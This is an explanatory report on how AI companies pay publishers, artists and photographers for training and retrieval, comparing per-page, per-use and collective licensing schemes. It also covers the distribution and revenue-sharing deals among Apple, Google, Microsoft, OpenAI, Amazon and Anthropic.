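The combined gain is largest at a price of $1, but the firm chooses 50 cents because it would have to pay any higher price on every unit it buys. At 50 cents, the original creator does half as much work as would maximize the combined gain.

Typical creators lose proportionally less. Their work overlaps, as when twenty newspapers report the same speech, so the best amount of effort from each is already low. If the firm buys much less than that, it starts to miss things that none of the others supply, so the value of an extra unit rises steeply and the firm stops cutting sooner. With very many similar creators, the value of another unit is inversely proportional to the square of the total. The best effort then varies with the cube root of 1/*c*, where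 *c* measures how quickly effort gets harder. The firm buys as if *c* were twice as large, so it buys 1/∛2, or about 79 per cent, of the best amount. If the best amount is 20 units, the firm buys almost 16.

Dai and colleagues call the difference between 50 and 79 per cent the "originality penalty". The firm leaves more of the valuable original work undone, even though with these numbers it pays 50 cents a unit for original work and 16 cents for typical work.

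A second version of the model follows the market over time. As AI improves, typical creators rely on it more, so their work becomes more alike and less useful for training. The firm pays everyone the same price, and the falling value of typical work holds that price down until original creators leave. Without them, the AI's accuracy has a ceiling, however much typical work the firm buys. If all the constants in the formula for that ceiling equal 1, unlimited typical work is worth about 0.62 of a single unit of original work.

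Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators at once. In the example above, it could offer the original creator $1 a unit, less a flat charge of $25. The creator would do 100 units, receive $75 and keep $25 after costs, twice as much as before. The firm would pay $75 for work worth $100 and keep the same $25 as before. Per-unit pricing alone cannot do this, because paying $1 a unit would leave the firm with nothing.

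The model assumes that the intermediary knows how original each creator's work is. It also assumes a single buyer, but News Corp has sold to both OpenAI and Meta, and creators can sell the same work to readers, so the real underpayment is probably smaller than the model predicts. Most training data already exists, and a low price today cannot reduce the effort that went into an article in 2010. The model therefore applies best to work not yet produced, such as next year's journalism. The long-run decline it predicts depends on the firm being unable to pay original creators a separate price.

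### Who gains from private deals

Michael Weinberg, a copyright specialist at New York University, argues that current deals favor large media companies. Such a company owns only a small part of the data a developer needs, but it can afford a lawsuit and attract public attention, so it can demand more than its contribution to the model would justify. It has no reason to negotiate for other owners, because each dollar it obtains leaves less for them. Weinberg expects an outcome like Spotify's, with substantial payments to a few large owners and little or nothing for everyone else.

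The evidence so far supports Weinberg on who gets paid. This is compatible with Dai and colleagues' model, because News Corp has bargaining power that a single novelist usually lacks. Kelly says that large publishers have lawyers and small ones mostly want readers to find them, while those in the middle have neither advantage. Sadeddine and colleagues think it inconceivable that every blogger and small newspaper could sign a licence with each developer. The comparison with Spotify may make the AI deals look better than they are, since an independent musician whose track passes 1,000 streams a year is owed something. Individual authors have done best in *Bartz*, where the class action let them threaten Anthropic together.

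Weinberg also worries that licences will shut out small AI developers. If courts took the deals as proof of a working market and required permission for training, only rich companies could afford to build new models. Weinberg believes training should be fair use, so this is partly an argument against paying for training data at all. The 2025 rulings by Alsup and Chhabria make the danger less immediate, because neither judge treated lost licence fees as harm.

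Opt-outs may already favour the established companies, though. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, estimated in 2024 that robots.txt files fully restricted more than a quarter of the most important and best-maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Most of those restrictions were about a year old. A new developer that obeys them cannot collect pages that OpenAI and Google copied freely before 2023, and must buy licences that they may never have needed.

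## How publishers and artists are paid when AI systems use their work

Payment is shifting from training to retrieval, and more than a dozen companies now offer publishers ways to charge for retrieval. The companies' schemes differ in what they count, who sets the price and how much the intermediary keeps, and none has become standard.

### Why the money is moving towards answers

American courts have not settled whether developers need permission to train on published work, so many buyers would rather wait than pay. In the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft, the Justice Department argued that training is fair use. But it conceded that an output that reconstructs and spreads an original work may not be "transformative", one of the tests for fair use.

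Documents from the same case suggest why answers carry more legal risk. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that its products "are largely substitutive, period", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that people had used chatbots instead of visiting the original sources. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, sums up the position by saying that the lawsuits are over training while the money is in answers.

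Most of that money still bypasses publishers. Data brokers such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily crawl the web and sell what they collect to AI developers and other businesses, in a market that one estimate puts at about $1 billion. Publishers try to keep crawlers out. People Inc., which owns People magazine and Investopedia, faces tens of thousands of distinct bots a day and blocks all but 38. But the share of AI bots that bypass voluntary restrictions rose from 3.3 per cent to 12.9 per cent in six months, according to Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*.

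The media analyst Brian Morrissey argues that prices are low because most content isn't unique. For an enchilada recipe, for example, an AI system needs only one source. Newspapers were just as replaceable in Google's search results.

### A fee for each page

The start-up TollBit was among the first to charge bots by the page. A publisher sets a price, and a bot must pay it to access the page. TollBit adds its own fee to the AI company's bill, so the publisher receives the full price it set.

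Cloudflare is a much larger gatekeeper, carrying traffic for more than a fifth of the web. Its version, announced in *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025), lets a publisher charge AI crawlers $0.001 or more for each page. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare bills the AI company and pays the publisher, but that Cloudflare does not publish its own share or name any crawler that pays.

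Publishers can check these charges because every paid request appears in their own server logs. But a crawler that stores a page pays for it once, no matter how many answers the AI service later writes from the copy. Payments could also shrink as crawlers become more efficient. Cloudflare's data suggest that over half of the traffic from well-behaved crawlers is requests for pages that have not changed, and the company is testing signals that would let crawlers skip those pages. That would cut publishers' server costs, but also the number of requests they could charge for.

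### Payment for each use

In July 2026 Cloudflare began to replace this system with one it calls Pay Per Use. Conroy explains in *Making AI search smarter* that a crawler might fetch a page once and use it for thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Under the new system, AI companies bring their own payment models and publishers decide whether to join. Ceramic.ai pays when a publisher's page appears in its search results. You.com lets an AI agent buy individual pieces of premium content as needed. Microsoft is testing a marketplace that also pays by use.

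Payment by use reflects the value of an article more closely than payment by page, but it is harder to check. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), Cloudflare handles the bills and payouts, but the AI companies report their own use, so a publisher relies on a count kept by the company that owes it money. Sony solved a similar problem by obtaining the right to inspect Spotify's usage logs, but a small newspaper could hardly afford such an inspection even if it had the right.

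Buyers and sellers also have to agree on what counts as a use. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) cites research by the marketing firm AirOps on more than 548,000 pages, which found that about 15 per cent of what ChatGPT retrieves reaches its final answers. Paying only for cited pages would leave out uncited sources that shaped the answer. Another study, of 1.4 million prompts, found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit to understand topics but rarely credits it.

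ProRata, a start-up founded by Bill Gross, who pioneered pay-per-click search advertising in the 1990s, pays publishers as a group half the revenue from its answer service. Its software estimates how much each source contributed to an answer and divides the publishers' half accordingly, so each publisher's income depends on an estimate it cannot easily test. ProRata's 50 per cent share is higher than the app stores' 30 per cent, but ProRata also has to pay for running the AI.

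### Google's "AI contribution" pilot

Google is testing a programme that pays publishers when their pages "significantly" contribute to answers in Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode. It has avoided the large lump-sum deals that OpenAI and others signed. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, found that Google had approached at least dozens of publishers by September, and that the offer appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones.

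A publisher that joins sees a monthly payment in Search Console, the dashboard where Google already reports search traffic, but not how Google calculated the payment. It can leave at any time, but if its payment falls from $400 to $300, it can't tell whether Google used fewer of its articles, judged them less significant or lowered the rate.

Google says the programme is an early pilot to learn how best to reward good content. Critics told Davies and Guaglione that it looked more like legal cover. Both may be right. Britain's competition regulator may yet consider payment terms, so Google has a reason to show that it already pays. Google may also have an innocent reason to keep the formula secret, since publishers who knew it could write pages to exploit it. Even so, Google is the buyer, decides what counts and is the only party that knows the price.

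### The Internet Licensing Collective

A **collective licence** covers many rights holders, who divide the fee by a common rule. The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), a non-profit, sells one to AI companies. It started in September 2025 as the RSL Collective, alongside a standard for stating licence terms in a form that crawlers can read. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the ILC launched under its new name in November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. Its first customer is Yahoo, for an AI answer service called Scout.

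Yahoo pays one blanket fee, which depends on revenue. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the ILC, would not disclose the amount (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). He argues that such a fee lets new AI companies start small and pay more as they grow.

The ILC's rule for dividing the fee resembles music streaming's pro-rata payout, except that the weight of each use depends on how much of a publisher's content the AI service uses and whether it credits the source. Deck (2026), in Nieman Lab, quotes an example in which checking a fact against an article might earn less than displaying detailed election results credited to the Associated Press.

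The collective will deduct its own costs. Digiday reported that it would take a cut of royalties but did not give a percentage. Studies cited in News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025) put the fees of collective licensing bodies at 5 to 30 per cent.

An AI company can license thousands of small sites through the ILC without negotiating with each. RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) lists Yahoo among the standard's first backers, so Yahoo's signature is weak evidence that Google or OpenAI would pay. Membership is also non-exclusive, according to WAN-IFRA (2026), the international association of news publishers, so members lose little by joining. But a large AI company could make separate deals with the few publishers it most needs and ignore the rest.

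The table compares the main schemes.

| Scheme | Who sets the price | What it counts | Who keeps what |
|---|---|---|---|
| TollBit | Publisher | Pages a bot fetches | Publisher keeps its price, and the AI company pays TollBit's fee |
| Cloudflare, per crawl | Publisher, from $0.001 | Pages a crawler fetches | Cloudflare takes an unpublished share |
| Cloudflare, per use | AI company proposes, publisher accepts or declines | Uses the AI company reports | Depends on the AI company's payment model |
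| ProRata | ProRata | Estimated contribution to each answer | Half to ProRata, half to publishers |
| Google's pilot | Google | "Significant" contributions, as Google judges them | Google pays a monthly sum by a secret formula |
| ILC | ILC and the AI company | Amount of use, and credit | Members share the fee after the ILC's cut |

### What 100,000 answers would earn

Suppose a newspaper's articles contribute to 100,000 AI answers in a month. The schemes would pay it very different amounts, and the following assumptions make them comparable:

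- The newspaper supplies a quarter of the material in each answer, on average.
- Each answer brings the AI service 1 cent in revenue.
- The answers use 500 different articles, one per answer. The newspaper charges the Cloudflare minimum of $0.001 a page, and no intermediary takes a share.
- Under the equal split, publishers receive half the revenue.
- Under the pool, the service writes 100 million answers a month and earns $1 million. It pays a percentage of that to a collective, which keeps a tenth for its costs. The collective's members supply half of all the material in the service's answers, and all uses count equally.

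Nobody has published the pool's percentage. The table uses 15 and 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue, the low and high ends of what the publishing analysts Mather Economics estimated collective licensing could generate. No AI company has agreed to pay at that level.

| Method | Calculation | Newspaper receives |
|---|---|---|
| Per page, service stores copies | 500 × $0.001 | $0.50 |
| Per page, service fetches the article for every answer | 100,000 × $0.001 | $100 |
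| Per page, service also pays for pages it fetches but does not use | 100,000 ÷ 0.15 × $0.001 | $667 |
| Equal split | 100,000 × $0.01 × ½ × ¼ | $125 |
| Pool, 15% of revenue | $1m × 15% × 90% × 0.05% | $67.50 |
| Pool, 35% of revenue | $1m × 35% × 90% × 0.05% | $157.50 |

The newspaper's share of the members' material is 0.05 per cent, equivalent to 25,000 whole answers out of 50 million. The third row applies AirOps's 15 per cent to the newspaper's own pages.

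Under per-page pricing, the payment for the same 100,000 answers varies more than a thousandfold, depending on how the service stores and fetches pages. If the service keeps copies, the newspaper would have to charge 25 cents a page, 250 times the minimum, to match the equal split.

The pool payment depends on who else joins and how the collective weights each use. If the members supplied all the material and the fee stayed the same, the newspaper's payment at 15 per cent would fall from $67.50 to $33.75. If the collective instead counted a fact check as a quarter of a credited display, and the service used the newspaper only to check facts, the payment would fall from $67.50 to about $17. Payments under both the equal split and the pool also rise and fall with the assumed 1 cent of revenue. The table omits Google's pilot because Google has not published its formula.

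Lost visits offer a rough benchmark. Conroy cites a Pew Research Center study which found that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of Google searches with an AI summary, about half the rate without one. At that rate, websites would lose about 8,000 visits for every 100,000 answers. If a quarter of those visits would have gone to the newspaper, it would lose 2,000. Google's valuation of its links to Canadian news sites works out at about 7 Canadian cents a visit, so the loss would be about C$140, or roughly US$100.

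The equal split would therefore roughly make up for the lost visits, and the pool might too. But Google had an interest in valuing visits highly, while a newspaper that turns readers into subscribers may lose much more than 7 cents per visit. Many questions that people ask chatbots would never have led to a visit.

### The Open Markets Institute's study

The Open Markets Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against monopoly power, published a study of this market in 2026. Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya based it on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups. Radsch summarised it for Brookings, which receives donations from Google and Microsoft.

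The study divides the market into three tiers. Large publishers sign confidential deals with AI companies. Others use intermediaries such as TollBit, ProRata, Cloudflare and Microsoft. Most local newspapers, publishers in languages other than English, and individual creators receive nothing.

Even publishers with deals have lost readers. At first they received noticeably more clicks from AI systems than publishers without deals. By the last quarter of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, as their click-through rates fell to about a sixth of their earlier level. Publishers without deals still received fewer clicks, but their rates fell by a smaller proportion. In a Reuters Institute survey, only a third of users said they consistently clicked through to sources in AI search answers, and the true share may be lower. Pew found that people clicked a link inside Google's AI summaries in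 1 per cent of searches that showed a summary.

Radsch also describes a "double bind" in which AI answers reduce publishers' traffic and so push them towards licensing income, while some of the companies that provide those answers also run the licensing systems. Start-ups offer an alternative, but most depend on venture capital and could be bought by a large technology company. Radsch compares this with online advertising, where Google came to dominate a market that once had many independent firms.

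The study mainly warns that deal structures, prices and take rates will be "difficult to dislodge" once they become normal. The four older cases make this plausible, but interviews from a market's first years cannot show that its terms will last. So far the terms have changed quickly. Cloudflare, for example, moved from charging by the page to charging by use within a year. The intermediaries and the records they hold may last longer than the terms.

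The institute's remedies fit its long-standing aims, so its diagnosis deserves some caution. It wants governments to require disclosure of deal terms, let publishers bargain together and consider a statutory licence. Such a licence would allow works to be used without individual consent, at a rate set by law or by a public body. Radsch says studies for the European Parliament and Britain's House of Lords reached strikingly similar conclusions. The two studies agree on much of the problem, but the European study favours a statutory licence, while the Lords committee wants to let copyright owners keep the right to refuse.

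### Licences for AI music

In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, two services that turn a written description into a finished song, for training on their recordings. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both services the following month. The settlements included licences for new versions of the services. Another start-up, Klay, signed licences with all three major labels that November.

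The labels used the licences to control where AI songs could go. Udio stopped users from downloading the songs they make, which keeps those songs off Spotify, where they would compete for a share of the royalty pool. Suno agreed to limit downloads to paying users.

Universal said its artists could choose whether to take part. Warner promised artists and songwriters control over the use of their names, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI songs. That list does not include recordings, which usually belong to the label, so artists might be able to refuse imitations of their voices but not the use of their recordings in training.

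None of the companies announced a royalty rate or a method for dividing the money when they made these deals. Irving Azoff, a manager who founded the Music Artists Coalition, warned that artists could end up on the sidelines. Artists who can't see the terms can accept or refuse a deal but can't judge the price. Because no particular recording earned the settlement payments, they also raise the question that artists' managers asked about Spotify's unearned advances.

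Songwriters' societies have been more open. In 2024 GEMA, the German society that brought the Munich case over song lyrics, proposed that AI music providers pay 30 per cent of their net income. Even when a rate is public, the money may not reach the people who made the work. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study of the European rules, under which licence fees go to rights holders and not necessarily to authors. The study considers levies on AI companies and rights to payment that authors would keep after selling their copyright.

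### How paying creators can cost them sales

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells both human and AI-generated work, as the photography site Shutterstock does. It finds that a rule requiring payment for training data can reduce sales of human work, even though creators earn more.

Suppose the site has two photographers and 1,000 customers. The stronger photographer's picture is worth $7 to a customer whose taste it matches exactly, and the weaker photographer's is worth $4. Both are worth less to customers with other tastes. An AI image matches every customer's taste and is worth $5.50, as long as the site can train on both photographers' work. Each photographer receives 30 per cent of the revenue from their own pictures. The weaker one will leave the site if they earn less than about $52, and would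 then withdraw their pictures from the training data.

The platform charges one price for all photographs and another for AI images. The table applies the formulas in the model to these numbers.

| | No payment for training | Payment required |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a photograph | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI image | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger photographer's sales | 349 | 75 |
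| AI images sold | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $52 | $763 |
| Stronger photographer's income | $367 | $904 |
| Platform's income | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Customers' gain, after paying | $621 | $28 |

If the platform doesn't pay photographers for AI training, it keeps all $5.50 from each AI image but only $2.46 from each photograph. It would like to sell more AI images, but the weaker photographer has to sell enough pictures to earn $52, so the platform keeps the price of photographs low.

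When payment is required, the photographers share 30 per cent of AI revenue equally. The weaker photographer's half comes to $763, so the platform no longer needs to protect that photographer's sales. It raises the price of photographs to $6.25, and most customers switch to AI images, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. If the AI matched the stronger photographer's quality, the platform would sell no photographs.

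Both photographers earn much more in this model, so displacement does not leave them poor. Customers lose most of their gain, and the platform earns $400 less, so with these numbers it would pay only if a law required it.

The result depends on the photographers being able to withdraw their data. If the site had a permanent licence to their old work, it would have less reason to protect their sales, even if it paid them nothing for training. The result also depends on customers finding the AI easy to use. If getting a good image took more than about $3.60 worth of effort, the weaker photographer would start selling pictures again. And if the platform paid photographers according to how much their work improved the AI, one who contributed little might not earn enough to stay.

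The model fits stock photography better than news, because Shutterstock can raise the price of photographs, while OpenAI and Google do not set the price of newspaper subscriptions. A music service that sold both recordings and AI-generated songs would be a closer match.

The effect of payment also depends on what it rewards. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models a platform where creators choose between making work by hand, at a cost, and generating it with AI for free. The AI produces too much of some kinds of work and too little of others. In the model, paying creators a bonus based on what they publish encourages more of the handmade work that audiences value, even though the platform cannot tell which work is AI-generated. The bonus can also increase the platform's profit.

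## Who pays for distribution and access to AI models

Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, but Apple pays Google for the AI models behind Siri. The payments run in opposite directions because Google sells advertisements beside its search results, while in Siri it supplies one component of Apple's product. Most contracts for distributing AI models are only a year or two old, and companies have already rewritten several of them.

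### Placement on phones, browsers and office software

Apple and Google jointly announced in January 2026 that Apple would build the next generation of its own models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology under a "multi-year" contract (Google, 2026). The companies did not disclose the price, which press reports put at about $1 billion a year. A person familiar with the deal said it was not exclusive, according to TechBriefly (2026), and Apple had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before choosing Google's. Apple presented the new Siri in June (Gulf News, *Apple bets on AI again*, 2026).

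Siri runs on Gemini models but is a different product from Google's Gemini assistant (Lovejoy, 2026, *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*). Apple offers it under its own name and runs it on its own devices and servers. Google therefore has no advertising income from Siri to share with Apple. It only receives a fee from Apple, about a twentieth of what Google paid Apple for search in 2022.

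Replacing Gemini should also be easier for Apple than replacing Google Search. Apple expected many users to go back to Google if it changed the search default, but few people will look for a model whose name they never saw. Apple would still have to find a supplier with a model of similar quality, adapt its software to that model and test it again.

Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, argues that Apple's deal to use Gemini on iPhones risks making it too dependent on a competitor. Joux (2026), in *Apple s'associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone*, also calls the deal risky, because Gemini models are now on both iPhones and Android phones. How much power the deal gives Google depends on how good the alternatives are when the contract comes up for renewal. Apple had at least three suppliers to choose from in 2025, which suggests that it could switch.

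Other placements have different terms:

| Placement | Who pays | Length | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini models in Siri, 2026 | Apple pays Google | Multi-year | Reportedly not |
| ChatGPT as an option in Siri, 2024 | Reportedly neither company | Unpublished | No |
| Gemini app on Samsung phones, 2025 | Google pays Samsung | At least two years when signed | US judgment now bans exclusivity |
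| Copilot in Microsoft 365 | Subscribers pay Microsoft | Monthly or yearly | Microsoft uses several suppliers' models |

A Google executive revealed in testimony in April 2025 that Google paid Samsung a monthly sum for each phone and a share of the Gemini app's advertising revenue, terms much like those in its search contracts. The search judgment now limits such deals to one year at a time in the United States. It does not obviously limit a contract in which Apple is the buyer.

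A company that owns widely used software can place an assistant there without paying anyone. Google built Gemini into Chrome. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to American consumers' Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the price of the Personal plan from $6.99 to $9.99 a month, whether or not a subscriber used the assistant. Existing subscribers could avoid the increase by moving to a plan without Copilot. Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had hidden this option from about 2.7 million customers.

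Microsoft has also added Anthropic's Claude models to parts of Copilot, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026). Subscribers can't change supplier as easily. They can open a rival assistant in a browser, but Copilot already has access to the documents and emails they keep in Microsoft 365. With both Siri and Copilot, the company that owns the product can replace the model more easily than its customers can replace the product.

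### Fees on purchases, apps and advertising

The first known commission inside ChatGPT was far lower than the app stores' 30 per cent. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from some online shops within a conversation, and said that merchants would pay a small fee on each sale. Shopify, which runs online shops for many merchants, reportedly put the fee at 4 per cent in January 2026. In March OpenAI retreated from the scheme and let merchants use their own checkouts.

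On a $50 pair of shoes, a 4 per cent commission is $2 and a 30 per cent commission is $15. A shop that makes $5 profit on the shoes could pay only the lower commission. Shops also have other ways to reach customers, including their own websites. Apple takes no commission on physical goods, so the app stores are not a close precedent.

OpenAI has been slower to set terms for developers. In January 2024 it promised to pay people who built custom versions of ChatGPT according to how much others used them, but that spring it tested payments with only a small group. It opened ChatGPT to outside apps in October 2025 and said it would explain later how developers could earn money. That December it let apps send customers to the developers' own websites to buy physical goods, and was still considering how to handle digital goods. A commission on digital goods would be the closest equivalent to Apple's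 30 per cent.

AI companies pay the app stores' long-standing commission. When somebody buys a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription through the iPhone app, Apple's standard commission is $6 a month in the first year.

Advertising may become more important to OpenAI than commissions. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements with American users on its free and cheapest plans, and the first advertisers reportedly paid around $60 per thousand views, or $6 per hundred. If one viewer in a hundred bought something, the average purchase would have to be $150 for a 4 per cent commission to earn as much.

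Anthropic does not sell advertisements. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports no advertising tier or sponsored answers in the company's October prospectus for its planned stock market listing. Forgoing advertising costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use.

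Merchants can move between assistants fairly easily. OpenAI published its checkout method as an open standard, Google followed with its own in January 2026, and a shop can list the same products in both. People who use an assistant every day lose more by switching. ChatGPT can draw on past conversations, so someone who has spent a year telling it about their work or health would have to explain much of this again to a rival. Anthropic has tried to make switching easier with a tool that imports what another assistant has stored about a person.

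### The revenue share between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, supplying the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. It later put in much more, and OpenAI agreed to pay it a share of revenue, reportedly 20 per cent. The two companies have publicly changed their arrangement three times since the start of 2025:

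- In **January 2025** Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity, but kept the right to match other offers.
- In **October 2025** it gave up that right too. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the revenue share was to continue until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI system as capable as people.
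- In **April 2026** they set a fixed end date for the revenue share and removed most of the remaining exclusivity.

Under the April terms set out by OpenAI (2026), the company will pay Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, whatever progress its technology makes, up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others and sell through any cloud. New OpenAI products will still reach Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and in exchange it stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling them (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026)).

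Quartz (2026) cites a source who told CNBC that OpenAI's revenue share was still 20 per cent. The companies did not publish the cap on payments, but Particle News puts it at $38 billion. At 20 per cent, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. The table assumes that the cap counts payments from the start of 2026 and that OpenAI's revenue starts at $30 billion and rises by $30 billion a year.

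| Year | OpenAI's revenue | 20% share | Paid under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $30bn | $6bn | $6bn |
| 2027 | $60bn | $12bn | $12bn |
| 2028 | $90bn | $18bn | $18bn |
| 2029 | $120bn | $24bn | $2bn |
| 2030 | $150bn | $30bn | $0 |
| **Total** | **$450bn** | **$90bn** | **$38bn** |

Under these assumptions, OpenAI pays 8.4 per cent of its revenue over the five years, although the stated rate never changes. The cap saves it more if it grows faster.

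Most of what Microsoft earns from OpenAI comes from selling it computing. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to press reports of its accounts. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 per cent of all its revenue, that came to about $2.6 billion, roughly 15 per cent of what Microsoft received.

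The total has grown quickly since then. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026), and $10 billion in the following quarter. That quarter's figure was about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

OpenAI can now choose other clouds, but it still has to honour $250 billion of Azure purchases, which 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) describes as still planned. index.vn reports that OpenAI also added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), while Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. AWS also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. OpenAI has therefore replaced one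 nearly exclusive relationship with large commitments to two suppliers, one of which has a new exclusive right.

### Resale through cloud companies

Many businesses buy access to AI models through a cloud company they already use. AWS, for instance, sells Claude through its Bedrock service and also owns a large stake in Anthropic (Fortune (2026)). The customer gets one bill and one set of security checks, and the cloud company keeps part of the price.

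Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That was about $7.8 billion in six months, compared with less than $5 million in all of 2023.

The share of sales that cloud companies keep is hard to see in the headline figures. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. If AWS kept a hypothetical $20 of a customer's $100 payment for Claude, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and $20 in costs. A company that reported only the $80 it received would show less revenue but the same profit.

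The resellers are also Anthropic's suppliers and competitors. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, according to Rijo's reading of the prospectus, including at least $110 billion to AWS between May 2026 and April 2036. Amazon and Google also hold stakes in Anthropic. If Anthropic objected to a reseller's cut, it would be bargaining with a company that supplies its computing and could promote its own models instead. But Amazon would lose by pushing too hard, because the value of its stake and its cloud sales both depend on Anthropic's growth.

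OpenAI's experience suggests businesses are more attached to their cloud than to a particular model. In an April 2026 memo, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers. Many of them kept their data with Amazon and wanted to buy models there. Resale makes it easy to switch models within one cloud, but it also gives customers another reason to stay with that cloud. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, offers several developers' models through one account.

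### Bans on building rivals, and models for approved customers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have terms that forbid paying customers to use a model's outputs to build competing models. The bans are mainly aimed at **distillation**, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. They can make switching harder, because a business that has paid for millions of good answers may not be able to train its own replacement on them.

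Developers have had trouble enforcing these terms. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The ban is easier to enforce against a customer with a contract and a reputation to protect than against a rival using false names.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also argued in court that they may train on books and articles without consent, yet they require consent for training on their models' answers. The two positions are legally compatible because customers accept the restriction by contract, while most authors never had a contract with the developers. But a publisher negotiating a licence could fairly ask for the same protection.

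Some models are not on general sale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations an early version of its Claude Mythos model so that they could find and fix security flaws in important software. It withheld the model from the public because attackers could use the same capabilities. OpenAI gives verified security specialists fuller access to its models. These restrictions are for safety, but they also affect competition, because a security company without approval can't buy the access that an approved rival has. Approval from one developer does not carry over to another.

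### How easily customers change models

Software normally reaches a model through a programming interface, a fixed format for requests and answers. Several model developers, including Google and DeepSeek, accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can sometimes change supplier by editing only the web address, account key and model name.

Free alternatives also limit what suppliers can charge. Anyone can download an **open-weight** model and run it on their own computers or pay a cloud company of their choice to run it. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that its customer service system used 13 models and relied heavily on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. He described Qwen as fast and cheap.

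A mid-2025 survey of 150 technical managers by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that only 11 per cent had changed model supplier in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23 per cent had changed nothing. Yet Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models had fallen from 50 to 25 per cent since late 2023, while Anthropic's had risen from 12 to 32 per cent. These findings could both be true if businesses rarely abandon a supplier but often give new work to another one.

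Anthropic's recent results also suggest that spending moves quickly. Its revenue grew by 144 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026, and by 45 per cent in the third, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of the slowdown to stronger rival models, though seasonal demand and concerns over how long Anthropic keeps customers' data may also have contributed. Customers still spent more in total, so the slowdown is evidence of where they put additional work, not of a mass departure.

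Switching models is harder for a business that has built a lot around one. Instructions that work well with Claude may work badly with Gemini, and a bank or hospital has to test the new model before relying on it. A business that has paid a developer to customise a closed model usually can't take that version elsewhere.

Contracts can add to these costs. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while it has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for even if it doesn't need it. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving business customers to multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, with a fixed minimum spend in return for lower prices.

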